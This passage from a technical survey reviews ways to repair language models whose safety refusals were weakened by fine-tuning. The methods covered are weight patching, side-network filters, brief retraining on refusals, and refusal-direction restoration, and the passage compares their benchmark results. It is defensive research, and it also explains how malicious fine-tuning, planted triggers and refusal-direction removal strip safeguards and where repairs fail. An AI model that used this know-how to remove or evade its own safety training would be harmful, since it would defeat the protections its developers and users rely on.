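where $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This takes about 1/250 of the time to compute, and it often gave better results. But it isn't a true projection, because it also changes the length of the update. The most it can stretch any vector is $\sigma_1^2 / \|V\|_F$, where $\sigma_1$ is the most that $V^\top$ can stretch one. This is never more than $\sigma_1$ itself. If alignment changed a layer only slightly, so that $\sigma_1$ is well below 1, multiplying by $C$ shrinks the update in every direction and moves the layer most of the way back to the aligned model. Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by undoing the fine-tuning in the layers it selects. The similarity test cannot detect this, because cosine similarity ignores length.

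With the exact formula, $\hat{C}$ is the identity matrix whenever $V$ is square and invertible, so the projection changes nothing.

### Restoring or removing selected weights

Changing whole layers can damage weights that the new skill depends on. In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) try to replace only the weights that matter for safety. Their method assumes that both the alignment and the later fine-tuning are LoRA corrections of the form $BA$.

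The first step is to build a reference that is safer than the original. Yi and colleagues take an early version of the alignment correction, $W_0$, and a better one, $W_a$, and continue in the same direction:

$$W_e = (1 + \beta)\,W_a - \beta\,W_0$$

The method then looks for the entries of the reference that contribute most to its answers on safety examples, and marks the top 20% with masks $M_B$ and $M_A$. It compares these entries with the same ones in the fine-tuned model, layer by layer. Layers are chosen at random for repair, with better odds for those that have changed more. In a chosen layer, the new correction is:

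$$W' = (M_B \odot B_e)(M_A \odot A_e) + \big((1 - M_B) \odot B_t\big)\big((1 - M_A) \odot A_t\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the subscripts $e$ and $t$ stand for the reference model and the fine-tuned model. The marked entries come from the reference model and the rest from the fine-tuned model.

In tests from late 2024, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 1,000 examples, 5% of them harmful and the rest math problems. The repair lowered the share of harmful answers from 53.2% to 15.4%, and math accuracy rose from 51.0% to 55.6%. Safe LoRA lowered the harmful share only to 45.0%, and accuracy fell to 27.2%.

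How well NLSR works depends on the quality of the original alignment. When Yi and colleagues aligned the model by training it to imitate good answers, without comparisons between better and worse ones, the repair lowered the share of harmful answers only from 53.3% to 46.6%. They also aligned the model themselves, with 2,000 examples. Developers usually release a chat model without a separate alignment correction or an earlier version of the model, so few people trying to repair one would have what NLSR requires.

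*Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment* (2025) has a simpler source for its replacements. It copies selected weights back from the original aligned model and reverses copies that do too much damage to the new skill. If $m$ is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for the others, the result is:

$$\theta' = m \odot \theta_{\text{aligned}} + (1 - m) \odot \theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

Patching requires the original model and can only restore safety to that model's level. Choosing which weights to patch also takes gradient calculations, so it is slower than simple arithmetic.

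Other methods delete weights without replacing them. Antidote (2025), by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, runs harmful examples through the fine-tuned model and gives each weight a score:

$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

$\|X_j\|_2$ measures how large the input to that weight is across all the examples. Antidote sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. It needs harmful examples but no reference model, so it is one of the few options for someone with only the tampered checkpoint. But a weight that scores high on harmful text may be just as important for ordinary text.

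IRR, short for "identify, remove and recalibrate", works on the fine-tuning update $\delta$ instead of the full weights. It removes the changes that appear to conflict with safety and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate:

$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + (1 - m) \odot \delta + c$$

Here $m$ marks the changes to remove and $c$ is the adjustment. IRR requires the aligned model and a way to identify unsafe changes. If a change supports both the new skill and the harmful behavior, there is no right choice between keeping and removing it.

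### Cutting noise from the update

*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, May 2026) presents DG-Hard, a method that uses no information about safety. It assumes that a fine-tuning update consists of a few strong patterns, which carry the new skill, and a lot of random noise left over from training. The noise doesn't help the new skill but can damage older abilities, including refusals.

The method takes the difference $\Delta$ between the fine-tuned weights and the weights before fine-tuning. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits each matrix $\Delta$ into simple patterns $u_i v_i^\top$, each with a strength $s_i$ called its singular value. DG-Hard keeps the patterns above a threshold:

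$$W' = W_{\text{before}} + \sum_{s_i > \tau} s_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \tau \approx 2.858 \times \text{median}(s) \ \text{ for a square matrix}$$

The threshold comes from a theorem about the best cutoff for separating a simple signal from random noise. If the singular values are 10, 6, 2, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the median is 1 and the threshold keeps only the patterns with values 10 and 6.

Abro and Tahir tested DG-Hard on 14 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On benchmarks where fine-tuning had lowered scores by at least 3 points, it recovered 81% of the loss on average. It also kept 97% of the performance on the new task and 73% of fine-tuning's incidental improvements on other tasks. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning recovered 76% of the loss but kept only 56% of those improvements.

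Six of the models were also tested for safety. Four had become less likely to refuse harmful requests, and DG-Hard recovered between 59% and 100% of the lost refusals. It also reduced one model's over-refusal rate from 15.6% to 4.0%, close to the original 2.8%. But in a Qwen model fine-tuned on medical questions, fine-tuning had raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 95.0% to 99.5%, and the repair lowered it to 91.5%.

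DG-Hard needs only the two checkpoints and outputs new weights within minutes, but the idea behind it suggests that it should fail in two cases. The first is malicious fine-tuning, which teaches the model to comply with harmful requests, so this compliance would probably be among the strong patterns that DG-Hard keeps. The second is a LoRA update, which has very few patterns. A rank-32 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has at least 4,064 singular values of zero, so the median and the threshold are also zero, and DG-Hard removes nothing except perhaps rounding errors. All 14 models had gone through full fine-tuning on harmless data, so the results cover neither case.

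### Adding a side network instead

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, July 2026) runs a small network alongside the fine-tuned model, without changing the model's weights. This side network reads the model's internal signals and scores each prompt between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful). If the score is high, the system refuses. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

A side network trained for one model may not suit another, because fine-tuning changes the internal signals. HyperSafe therefore uses a third network, a hypernetwork, to produce the side network's weights. Its inputs are the fine-tuned model's average signals on about 50 ordinary prompts from the model's new field:

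$$\theta_{\text{side}} = G(a_1, \dots, a_L)$$

$G$ is the hypernetwork and $a_l$ is the average signal at layer $l$. The method first requires training $G$ on many fine-tuned versions of the same original model. In each of three runs, Aliev and colleagues trained $G$ on 18 versions and tested it on four others. Once $G$ is trained, each new model needs no safety data or training. The side network adds 3% to 4% to the size of the model.

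On the 12 test datasets, fine-tuning had raised the average rate of harmful answers to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and the benchmark. HyperSafe brought this rate below 1% for every fine-tuned model. Llama Guard 4, a separate safety filter with 12 billion weights, missed 6.5% to 6.7% of the harmful prompts on the two benchmarks that neither system was trained on.

Average accuracy on the new tasks fell by less than 1 point, but the Llama version's accuracy at sorting news stories fell from 94.1% to 90.6%. The fine-tuned model still answers every prompt that the side network lets through, so the whole loss must come from the side network blocking harmless news stories. It blocked at least 3.5% of them, which would be a high rate of over-refusal for a public service.

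HyperSafe doesn't change the unsafe network, so it isn't a repair in the sense used here. Like an output filter, it protects only services that keep their weights private.

### SafeTune's shared comparison

The figures above come from different models, datasets and judges, so they can't show which patch is best. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SafeTune, a software library released in September 2026. The library covers four families of methods: patching the finished weights, fine-tuning again with a safety constraint, unlearning (further training that discourages harmful answers) and steering the model's internal signals while it runs. The main comparison leaves out steering because it produces no repaired checkpoint.

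Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on up to five kinds of harmless data, giving 16 model-dataset pairs. They trained each model with LoRA for one pass, using the same settings, then averaged the refusal rate over seven benchmarks of harmful prompts. The table gives the rate before fine-tuning and the change in percentage points.

| Model | Before | Math | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
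|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate in 15 of the 16 pairs. Training on math did little damage to any model, but the effect of training on code ranged from almost nothing for Qwen to a loss of 64.5 points for the smaller Llama. A developer can't predict the damage from the subject of the training data and has to measure it.

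The next table shows the best average refusal rate that each family achieved on four of the pairs.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Patching | Constrained fine-tuning | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
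| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The patch in this table is task arithmetic, which adds a safety vector much as RESTA does. It was the best method where there was little to repair. In the other three cases, it recovered most of the loss within seconds but didn't reach the original refusal rate. The two kinds of training did better in those cases but took hours. Constrained fine-tuning has the advantage of starting again from the undamaged model, but it needs the original training data, which a service that receives a finished model from a stranger won't have.

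Many of the repaired models refuse far more than the originals did. For patching, this is probably because Seth and colleagues made their safety vector by giving the original model extra safety training, so adding the vector can raise a model's refusal rate above the original's. This may be welcome if the original was too permissive, but it isn't realignment, and the refusal rates in the table don't show whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests. SafeTune can measure over-refusal separately, which a repairer should do before trusting a refusal rate of 99%.

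Refusal rates sometimes rose without a loss of other skills. Safe LoRA and the best constrained method each raised the math-tuned Llama's accuracy on school math problems by about 9 points. But SCRUB, a method borrowed from unlearning research, has no term that protects the model's other abilities, and it reduced accuracy on those problems to zero.

### When the benchmarks disagree

The seven benchmarks can support opposite conclusions about the same model. After medical fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B had a refusal rate of 79.5% on HarmBench but only 22.1% on AdvBench. The two benchmarks use different prompts and judges. AdvBench looks for common refusal phrases at the start of an answer, whereas HarmBench uses an AI model trained to recognize harmful answers. A rambling or useless reply could therefore fail on AdvBench but pass on HarmBench, which may account for part of the gap. Averaging makes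 the result less dependent on any one benchmark, but it combines different definitions of refusal.

A general safety benchmark can also miss the harm that matters most for a particular use. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful prompts fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but it stopped refusing prompts that invited illegal discrimination, and 95.8% of its answers to them cited characteristics such as sex or religion. Weight patching raised the general refusal rate to 93.5%, above the original, but 91.7% of its answers about loans still cited such characteristics, compared with 66.7% before fine-tuning.

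The strength of a patch also needs testing each time. In a medical case study with Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. Adding a safety vector at full strength lowered it further, to 13.5%, and reduced accuracy on medical questions to 20.7%. At one-fifth of that strength, the vector raised the refusal rate to 72.0% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 50.0%. RESTA, at a strength of 0.3, reached only 60.0% on HarmBench and made the model worse on AdvBench. The best patch, SafeMerge, blends weights only in layers that have moved away from the safety directions. It also reached 72.0% on HarmBench, with slightly higher medical accuracy and a much higher refusal rate on AdvBench.

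Seth and colleagues ran each experiment once, with one random seed and one training recipe. The three best patches differed by at most 0.3 percentage points across eight pairs, so they can't be ranked from these results. Large differences, such as the gap between patching and unlearning on the smaller Llama, are more credible, although longer training or full fine-tuning might change them too.

### Patches against malicious fine-tuning

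All the damage in SafeTune comes from harmless data, so the comparison says nothing about an adversary who trains the model to misbehave. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested several patches in that situation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct full fine-tuning on three harmful datasets and measured the share of safe answers to harmful prompts:

| Repair | 100 harmful examples | 500 harmful examples | 1,000 harmful examples |
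|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 10% | 11% |
| RESTA | 99% | 15% | 8% |
| EnchTable | 100% | 16% | 10% |
| Safe LoRA | 18% | 8% | 23% |
| SafeDelta | 18% | 12% | 15% |

EnchTable adds a scaled safety vector, like RESTA, and SafeDelta suppresses parts of the update that seem to affect safety. Adding a vector restored safety almost perfectly after training on the smallest dataset but was useless after training on the other two. RESTA's equation predicts this pattern, although the datasets also differ in content. More harmful training means a larger $\lambda$, so a fixed $\gamma$ eventually becomes too small. On a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, none of the four patches scored above 53% on any of the datasets.

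A stronger patch can restore more safety but also do more damage to a model's useful abilities. Li and colleagues varied RESTA's strength and applied the same setting to a maliciously trained model and a model trained to summarize conversations. As the malicious model's share of safe answers rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, the summarization model's summary score fell from 50.4 to 6.3. A hosting service that doesn't know which of its customers are malicious would have to choose a single setting for both kinds of model.

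Datasets that mix harmful examples with useful ones cause a similar problem. When Llama was trained on a mixture of math problems and harmful examples, SafeDelta made 98% of answers safe, but math accuracy fell from 40% to 2%. On a mixture of conversation summaries and harmful examples, Safe LoRA made 83% of answers safe, but the summary score fell from 47 to 8. In these cases the patch seems to have removed most of what the model had learned from the mixture, both useful and harmful.

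The direction of the patch may matter more than how it is applied. Li and colleagues' method, TRACE, learns its patch by gradient training against increasingly damaged copies of the model. When they replaced RESTA's safety vector with that patch, the best result for the same two customers was 97.8% safety with a summary score of 46.3.

### Does safety have its own part of the weights?

A patch is easiest to justify if safety sits in a separable part of the weights that a repairer can change without disturbing anything else. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights and found none.

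They began with the difference between each model's aligned and base versions and took its $k$ strongest directions. They also tried the difference that pure safety training makes. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on either math problems or harmful examples, and calculated how much of each update lay in those directions:

$$\mathcal{E}_k(\Delta) = \frac{\|P_k \Delta\|_F^2}{\|\Delta\|_F^2}$$

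$P_k$ is the projection onto the $k$ directions. The share of an update that lay in these directions was about the same for harmful updates as for math updates, and about the same as in randomly chosen directions. If the $k$ directions were specific to safety, the shares for harmful and math updates should have differed.

The directions did matter for behavior, but not only for safety. Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of each update that lay in these directions. Math updates then improved math more, and harmful updates did more harm, than when they used random directions. Any change in these directions seems to have a large effect on the model.

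In a more realistic test, the training data was 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples. Removing the part of the update that lay in the alignment directions lowered harmfulness and math accuracy together. Removing random directions lowered harmfulness at a similar rate but reduced accuracy less. Two further experiments were consistent with these results. Harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair of updates in one, and harmful and harmless prompts produced overlapping internal signals in the other.

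These results are especially hard to reconcile with Safe LoRA's approach, because it keeps the part of an update that lies in the alignment directions. According to Ponkshe and colleagues, a harmful update does the most harm for its size in those directions. This makes it more likely that Safe LoRA works by shrinking updates. Shrinking the same layers by the same amount without projecting them could test this. If the model became just as safe, the alignment directions would be irrelevant.

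*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) offers a possible explanation for the negative results. A single direction in a model often mixes several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that re-expresses the model's internal signals as a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once, so that each is more likely to stand for one concept. The paper measures how far an estimated safety subspace $\mathcal{U}$ is from the true one $\mathcal{V}$:

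$$E(\mathcal{U}, \mathcal{V}) = \|P_{\mathcal{U}} - P_{\mathcal{V}}\|_F$$

It proves that researchers can make this error as small as they like by searching among the sparse features, but can't reduce it below a certain level by searching the original signals.

The theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because it assumes that a fixed set of features is responsible for safety, and Ponkshe and colleagues question whether such a set exists. Both papers could be right, since their experiments searched only for linear directions in the original weights and signals, where the theorem also predicts trouble.

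A patch can be useful even if it can't perfectly separate safety from the new skill. NLSR and the milder patches in SafeTune improved safety with little or no loss of the new skill, which would be hard to explain if the two were completely entangled. But if they overlap even partly, stronger patches should harm the skill more, as happened when Li and colleagues increased the strength of RESTA. Patching is therefore most promising after light, accidental damage, when a weak patch may be enough.

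## Repair by brief retraining

Patching works best on light damage. When the damage is heavier, a repairer can instead train the tampered model for a few minutes on harmful requests paired with refusals. There is no proof that this works either, but in recent experiments it restored refusals in models maliciously trained on up to 1,000 examples, sometimes after training on a single refusal. The quick recovery suggests, though less strongly than it first appears, that the tampering left much of the model's safety behavior in place.

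### One question and one refusal

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained tampered models on one example, the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" with a two-sentence refusal. They trained each model on this example ten times, which takes a minute or two. The table shows the attack success rate before tampering, after fine-tuning on harmful examples, and after the repair.

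| Model | Original | 100 harmful examples | Repaired | 1,000 harmful examples | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 10.6% |

The repair preserved newly learned skills. After the Llama model learned to write database queries from data that also contained 100 harmful examples, the repair lowered its attack success rate from 96.7% to zero, while its query score fell only from 97.3 to 97.1. The four weight patches in the TRACE comparison did far worse on the same model after it was trained on 1,000 harmful examples, but that comparison used different data and judges.

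The method also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, where the attack success rate fell from 96.4% to zero. This repair used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many. A customer can therefore retrain a hosted model without access to its weights, as long as the provider still offers fine-tuning for it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested harder cases. In one, the harmful training data included the repair question itself, paired with a harmful answer. In another, the data planted a trigger. The repair brought the Llama model's attack success rate to zero in both cases, even on prompts that contained the trigger. However, other hidden misbehavior can survive retraining.

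All three repaired models in the table gave fewer harmful answers than the originals, so the repair overshot slightly. Scores for database queries and math would reveal over-refusal only if it were severe. Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as the earlier question about spotting a forgery, would be a better test. The repaired models may also have learned a stock reply. One of them refused a request about bombs and ended with "Please follow safety guidelines", which is nearly identical to the last sentence of the training example. The tests don't show whether these models would go back to refusing if a reply had already begun harmfully, so the repair could affect only the first few tokens of a reply.

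### Choosing the example

The example came from a pool of 256 harmful requests with refusals. To choose it, Zhang and colleagues searched for the training data that would bring the repaired model closest to two existing models:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{harmful}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{orig}} \,\|\, \pi_{w}\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{task}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{tam}} \,\|\, \pi_{w}\big)$$

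Here $w$ marks the chosen examples and $\pi_w$ is the model after training on them. The first term compares $\pi_w$ with the original model on harmful prompts, and the second compares it with the tampered model on the new task. The objective is nearly the same as the reference-model specification described earlier, but it is used here to select training data. The search requires the original model, but the selected example worked on every model tested, so a repairer without the original could reuse it.

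The topic of the example affects how well retraining restores safety. In a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with an attack success rate of 95.2%, training on one refusal about malware lowered the rate to 16.4%, one about personal financial advice lowered it to 15.2%, and one about fraud lowered it to 3.0%. Three examples with very general requests, such as "How can I cause damage?", lowered it to 0.3% or less. Adding more examples improved safety very little and began to reduce performance on the new task.

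### Why one example might be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain their result by the shape of the gradient, which is the list of numbers that tells training how to change each weight. For a matrix $W$ that multiplies an input $x_t$ at each token $t$, the gradient is a sum with one term per token:

$$G = \sum_{t} \delta_t\, x_t^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Here $\delta_t$ measures how the loss changes with the matrix's output at token $t$. The right-hand side is the gradient's singular value decomposition, the same calculation that DG-Hard applies to a fine-tuning update. The 20 strongest of thousands of possible patterns accounted for 86% to 95% of the safety gradient, measured by the sum of $\sigma_i^2$.

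The researchers then skipped training and subtracted the strongest patterns from the weights directly:

$$W' = W - \alpha\,\eta \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The constant $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\alpha$ is an adjustable strength. Between 20 and 50 patterns were enough to restore safety to roughly its level before tampering. In a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, setting $\alpha$ below 0.8 left many harmful answers, and setting it above 1.2 made the model refuse harmless requests. The best range was narrow, about 1.0 to 1.2.

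They also prove that the number of updates doesn't depend on the size of the model. If the curvature of the loss is concentrated in about $r$ directions, and some other standard conditions hold, the loss comes within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum $L^*$ after

$$t = O\!\left(r \cdot \frac{\ell}{\mu} \cdot \log\frac{L(\theta_0) - L^*}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

updates. Here $L(\theta_0)$ is the loss at the start, $\ell$ is the largest curvature, and $\mu$ measures how steep the loss remains away from its minimum. This matches what happened with the versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, which all recovered within ten passes.

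This account is incomplete. The gradient has one term per token, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens in the example. A short math problem would have a low-rank gradient too. The theorem also concerns only the loss on the training data, so it doesn't rule out a model that learns to refuse one question perfectly while still answering all the others.

The refusal may spread to other requests because different refusals push the weights in similar directions. The best evidence is that the gradient from one general example overlaps strongly with the average gradient over the whole pool, by 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. But an average over 256 examples can contain so many patterns that it overlaps with almost anything, so measuring the overlap for harmless examples would be a useful check.

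### Ten examples, fifty examples and a prefix

*When Safety Routing Breaks* examines recovery from accidental damage. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, until their attack success rate was zero. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions with no harmful content. After 100 of these instructions, the attack success rates of the two Llama versions rose to 85.7% and 59.6%.

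Ten safety examples brought the rate back to zero in both model families. After fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary instructions, 50 safety examples were enough. The repair did not restore other abilities. Full fine-tuning on the 5,000 instructions had lowered one Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.5% to 30.6%, and the score was only 32.7% after the repair. In two of the eight models tested after this larger round of fine-tuning, the repair lowered accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, by 11 to 13 percentage points. A high refusal rate after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the model's other abilities are intact.

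The researchers also tried to restore safety without changing the model's weights, by starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" and letting the model continue. The attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. They argue that the model must still have had knowledge about safety, because a fixed phrase adds none.

As described earlier, a similar refusal opening worked just as well on a base model that had never had safety training, so the success of a prefix doesn't show that anything from the original safety training survived.

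### A pruned copy as the reference

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, looked for surviving safety behavior in models trained to reason at length. Several were "R1-distilled" models, which are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on long worked solutions. These models solve math problems well but answered 23% to 45% of harmful requests on one benchmark.

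The researchers suspected that the reasoning habit was masking refusals. To test this, they scored each weight much as Antidote does, then deleted those that ranked in the top 40% for reasoning problems but not in the top 30% for safety examples. The pruned models gave clearly fewer harmful answers, whereas deleting a random 20% of the weights made no difference. This supports the masking explanation, although a model that reasons less well may also be less able to write a convincing harmful answer.

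The pruned copy is no longer good at its job, but it can serve as a reference model. The repair method, SafeReAct, trains small LoRA corrections on every fifth layer or so with two goals:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{align}} &= \sum_i \big\| h_i^{\theta}(x_{\text{harm}}) - h_i^{\text{pruned}}(x_{\text{harm}} + \text{reminder}) \big\| \\
L_{\text{retain}} &= \sum_i \big\| h_i^{\theta}(x_{\text{useful}}) - h_i^{\text{tuned}}(x_{\text{useful}}) \big\|
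\end{aligned}
$$

Here $h_i$ is the internal signal at layer $i$. On harmful prompts, the signal should match that of the pruned copy, whose input also includes a reminder not to produce harmful content. On useful prompts, it should stay as it was in the unpruned model. Training starts by weighting only the first goal and ends by weighting both equally. It takes 300 steps and requires harmful prompts, but not written refusals or the original model.

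| Model | Harmful answers | Accuracy in its field |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 33% → 0% | 88% → 87% (math) |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 45% → 1% | 92% → 91% (math) |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 23% → 0% | 94% → 94% (math) |
| OpenThinker, 7B | 43% → 0% | 93% → 91% (math) |
| Llama-3-8B-UltraMedical | 66% → 6% | 77% → 74% (medicine) |

Li and colleagues used the benchmark in this table to decide how much to prune, so these results may be slightly optimistic. On XSTest, which they did not use for that decision, the four reasoning models' share of harmful answers fell from 8–27% to 2–5%, while over-refusal rose by at most 2 points. By comparison, training the 8B model on SafeChain, a set of more than 50,000 safety examples with long reasoning, left 27% of its answers harmful and reduced its math accuracy to 63%. More safety data is not necessarily better if it differs greatly from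 the model's normal writing.

### Bypassed or erased?

If tampering only bypasses a model's safety behavior, the model still detects harmful requests but no longer acts on that detection. A small repair can then reconnect detection to the safety behavior, and it should also work on requests that aren't in the training examples. If tampering erases the behavior, a repair has to teach it again, and the model may learn only what the examples cover.

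*When Safety Routing Breaks* supports the first view with measurements inside the model. The researchers applied the last layer's scoring matrix to the signals at earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, and compared the scores of typical refusal words with those of typical compliance words. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher. The refusal signal was still present but outweighed by the compliance signal, which is consistent with a bypass.

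In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the tampered model's internal signal at one layer with the aligned model's signal for the same prompt. Doing this at the final layer restored 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance scores. The signal after that layer almost entirely determines the next token's scores, so replacing it would have worked wherever the damage was. The result therefore does not establish the researchers' conclusion that the final layer controls the switch between refusal and compliance.

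The answer also seems to depend on the type of tampering. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, tampered with a Qwen and a Llama model in three ways. They trained the models to imitate harmful answers, trained them with rewards for complying, or edited the weights to remove the "refusal direction", which is a direction in the internal signals that separates harmful from harmless prompts. They then tried to repair each model by restoring its signal along that direction:

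$$h' = h + \lambda\,(\alpha_{\text{orig}} - \alpha_{\text{tam}})\,v$$

Here $v$ is the refusal direction, and $\alpha_{\text{orig}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{tam}}$ are the strengths of the original and tampered models' signals along it. At $\lambda = 1$, the repair restores the original strength and leaves the rest of the signal unchanged. This worked well after the direct edit, partly after reward training, and hardly at all after imitation training.

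The amount of refusal signal that survives tampering is a poor guide to how easily a model can recover. The direct edit removed almost all of the signal but was the easiest to repair, even though reward training left much more of it. Recovery depends more on whether the repair matches the damage, and restoring one direction almost exactly reverses an edit that removed it.

Imitation training spreads its changes more widely than reward training, so correcting one direction is not enough. One-example training has still repaired similar damage because it can change many directions in every layer. Kabir and Tiganj note that their learning rate for imitation was 100 times the rate for reward training, which may account for some of the difference. Their repair compares the tampered model with the original on every prompt, so it is useful for diagnosis but impractical as a fix.

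According to Li and colleagues, the R1-distilled reasoning models were not built on safety-aligned models, whereas OpenThinker was. SafeReAct worked equally well on both, so in the R1 models it can't have reactivated safety training from their starting models. The R1 models may have learned from ordinary text to recognize harmful requests, as other language models do, and needed only brief training to refuse them.

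Fine-tuning on harmless data can therefore reasonably be described as bypassing safety training, since the refusal signal visibly survives. After heavy malicious training, the model can probably still recognize harm, but it may have to relearn to refuse. Training a tampered chat model and a base model that never had safety training on the same ten safety examples could help distinguish bypassing from relearning. If the base model learned to refuse just as quickly, we could infer little from fast recovery about what survives tampering.

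### Training only the most sensitive layers

Most of the methods above update the whole model or a fixed set of layers. Another approach is to find the faulty part of the model first and train only that part, which should cause fewer unintended changes. *IRepair* (Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues, 2025) borrows this idea from software engineering, where "slicing" a program means isolating the statements that could have caused an error.

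IRepair divides the model into its transformer blocks, each of which contains an attention step and a feed-forward step. It repeats the following procedure throughout training:

1. It takes a small batch of bad answers and calculates the gradient of their loss. The sensitivity of each block is the length of its part of the gradient, $S_b = \|\nabla_{\theta_b} L_{\text{bad}}\|_2$.
2. It selects the block with the highest sensitivity and freezes the others.
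3. It trains the selected block on good answers to the same prompts. An optional preservation term penalizes changes in the model's predictions on ordinary text.

The method is called dynamic slicing because it can choose a different block for each batch. It changes only one block at a time, but the finished repair may have changed many.

Imtiaz and colleagues tested IRepair on toxic text from three older models with 0.8 to 1.6 billion weights. They compared it with training the whole model on clean text and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows averages over the three models. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better in both columns.

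| Repair | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 17.1 |
| Whole model, clean text | 27.8 | 22.3 |
| Whole model, clean text, preservation term | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| Whole model, DPO | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| IRepair | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| IRepair, preservation term | 4.9 | 19.0 |

IRepair reduced toxicity the most and had the smallest side effects on average. Part of its advantage may come from its learning rate, which was up to 50 times the rate for DPO. The researchers tuned the rate separately for each method. They argue that IRepair can tolerate a higher rate because it changes less of the model at each step.

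Repair depended heavily on which block was trained. When the researchers always trained the least sensitive block instead, average toxicity stayed at 41.1. When they picked the most sensitive block once and kept training it, toxicity was 40.9, or 28.0 with the preservation term. This fixed choice succeeded in only one model, where the most sensitive block was 28% more sensitive than the next. In the other two, the gap was 6.5% to 8%, so the fault was probably spread over several blocks. But one fixed repair barely changed the model's perplexity, which suggests training may have stopped before it had much effect.

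None of these models had received safety training, so the experiment tested whether repair could remove bad behavior, not whether it could restore lost safety behavior. High sensitivity shows that changing a block would strongly affect the bad answers, but the change might affect good answers just as strongly. It also doesn't prove that the block caused the fault. To restore lost refusals, a repairer could use harmful answers to choose the block, train it on refusals, and include harmless requests in the preservation term.

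### Matching the repair to the tampering

A company that receives a tampered model from a stranger usually doesn't know how it was tampered with. To test whether this matters, Rui Zhang and colleagues used six training methods to tamper with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (April 2026), then tried to realign each tampered model with each of the same six methods.

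Four of the methods train a model to imitate given answers while adjusting only a small number of added weights. They are LoRA, two variants called QLoRA and AdaLoRA, and IA3, which only rescales some internal signals. The other two learn from pairs of answers. DPO minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

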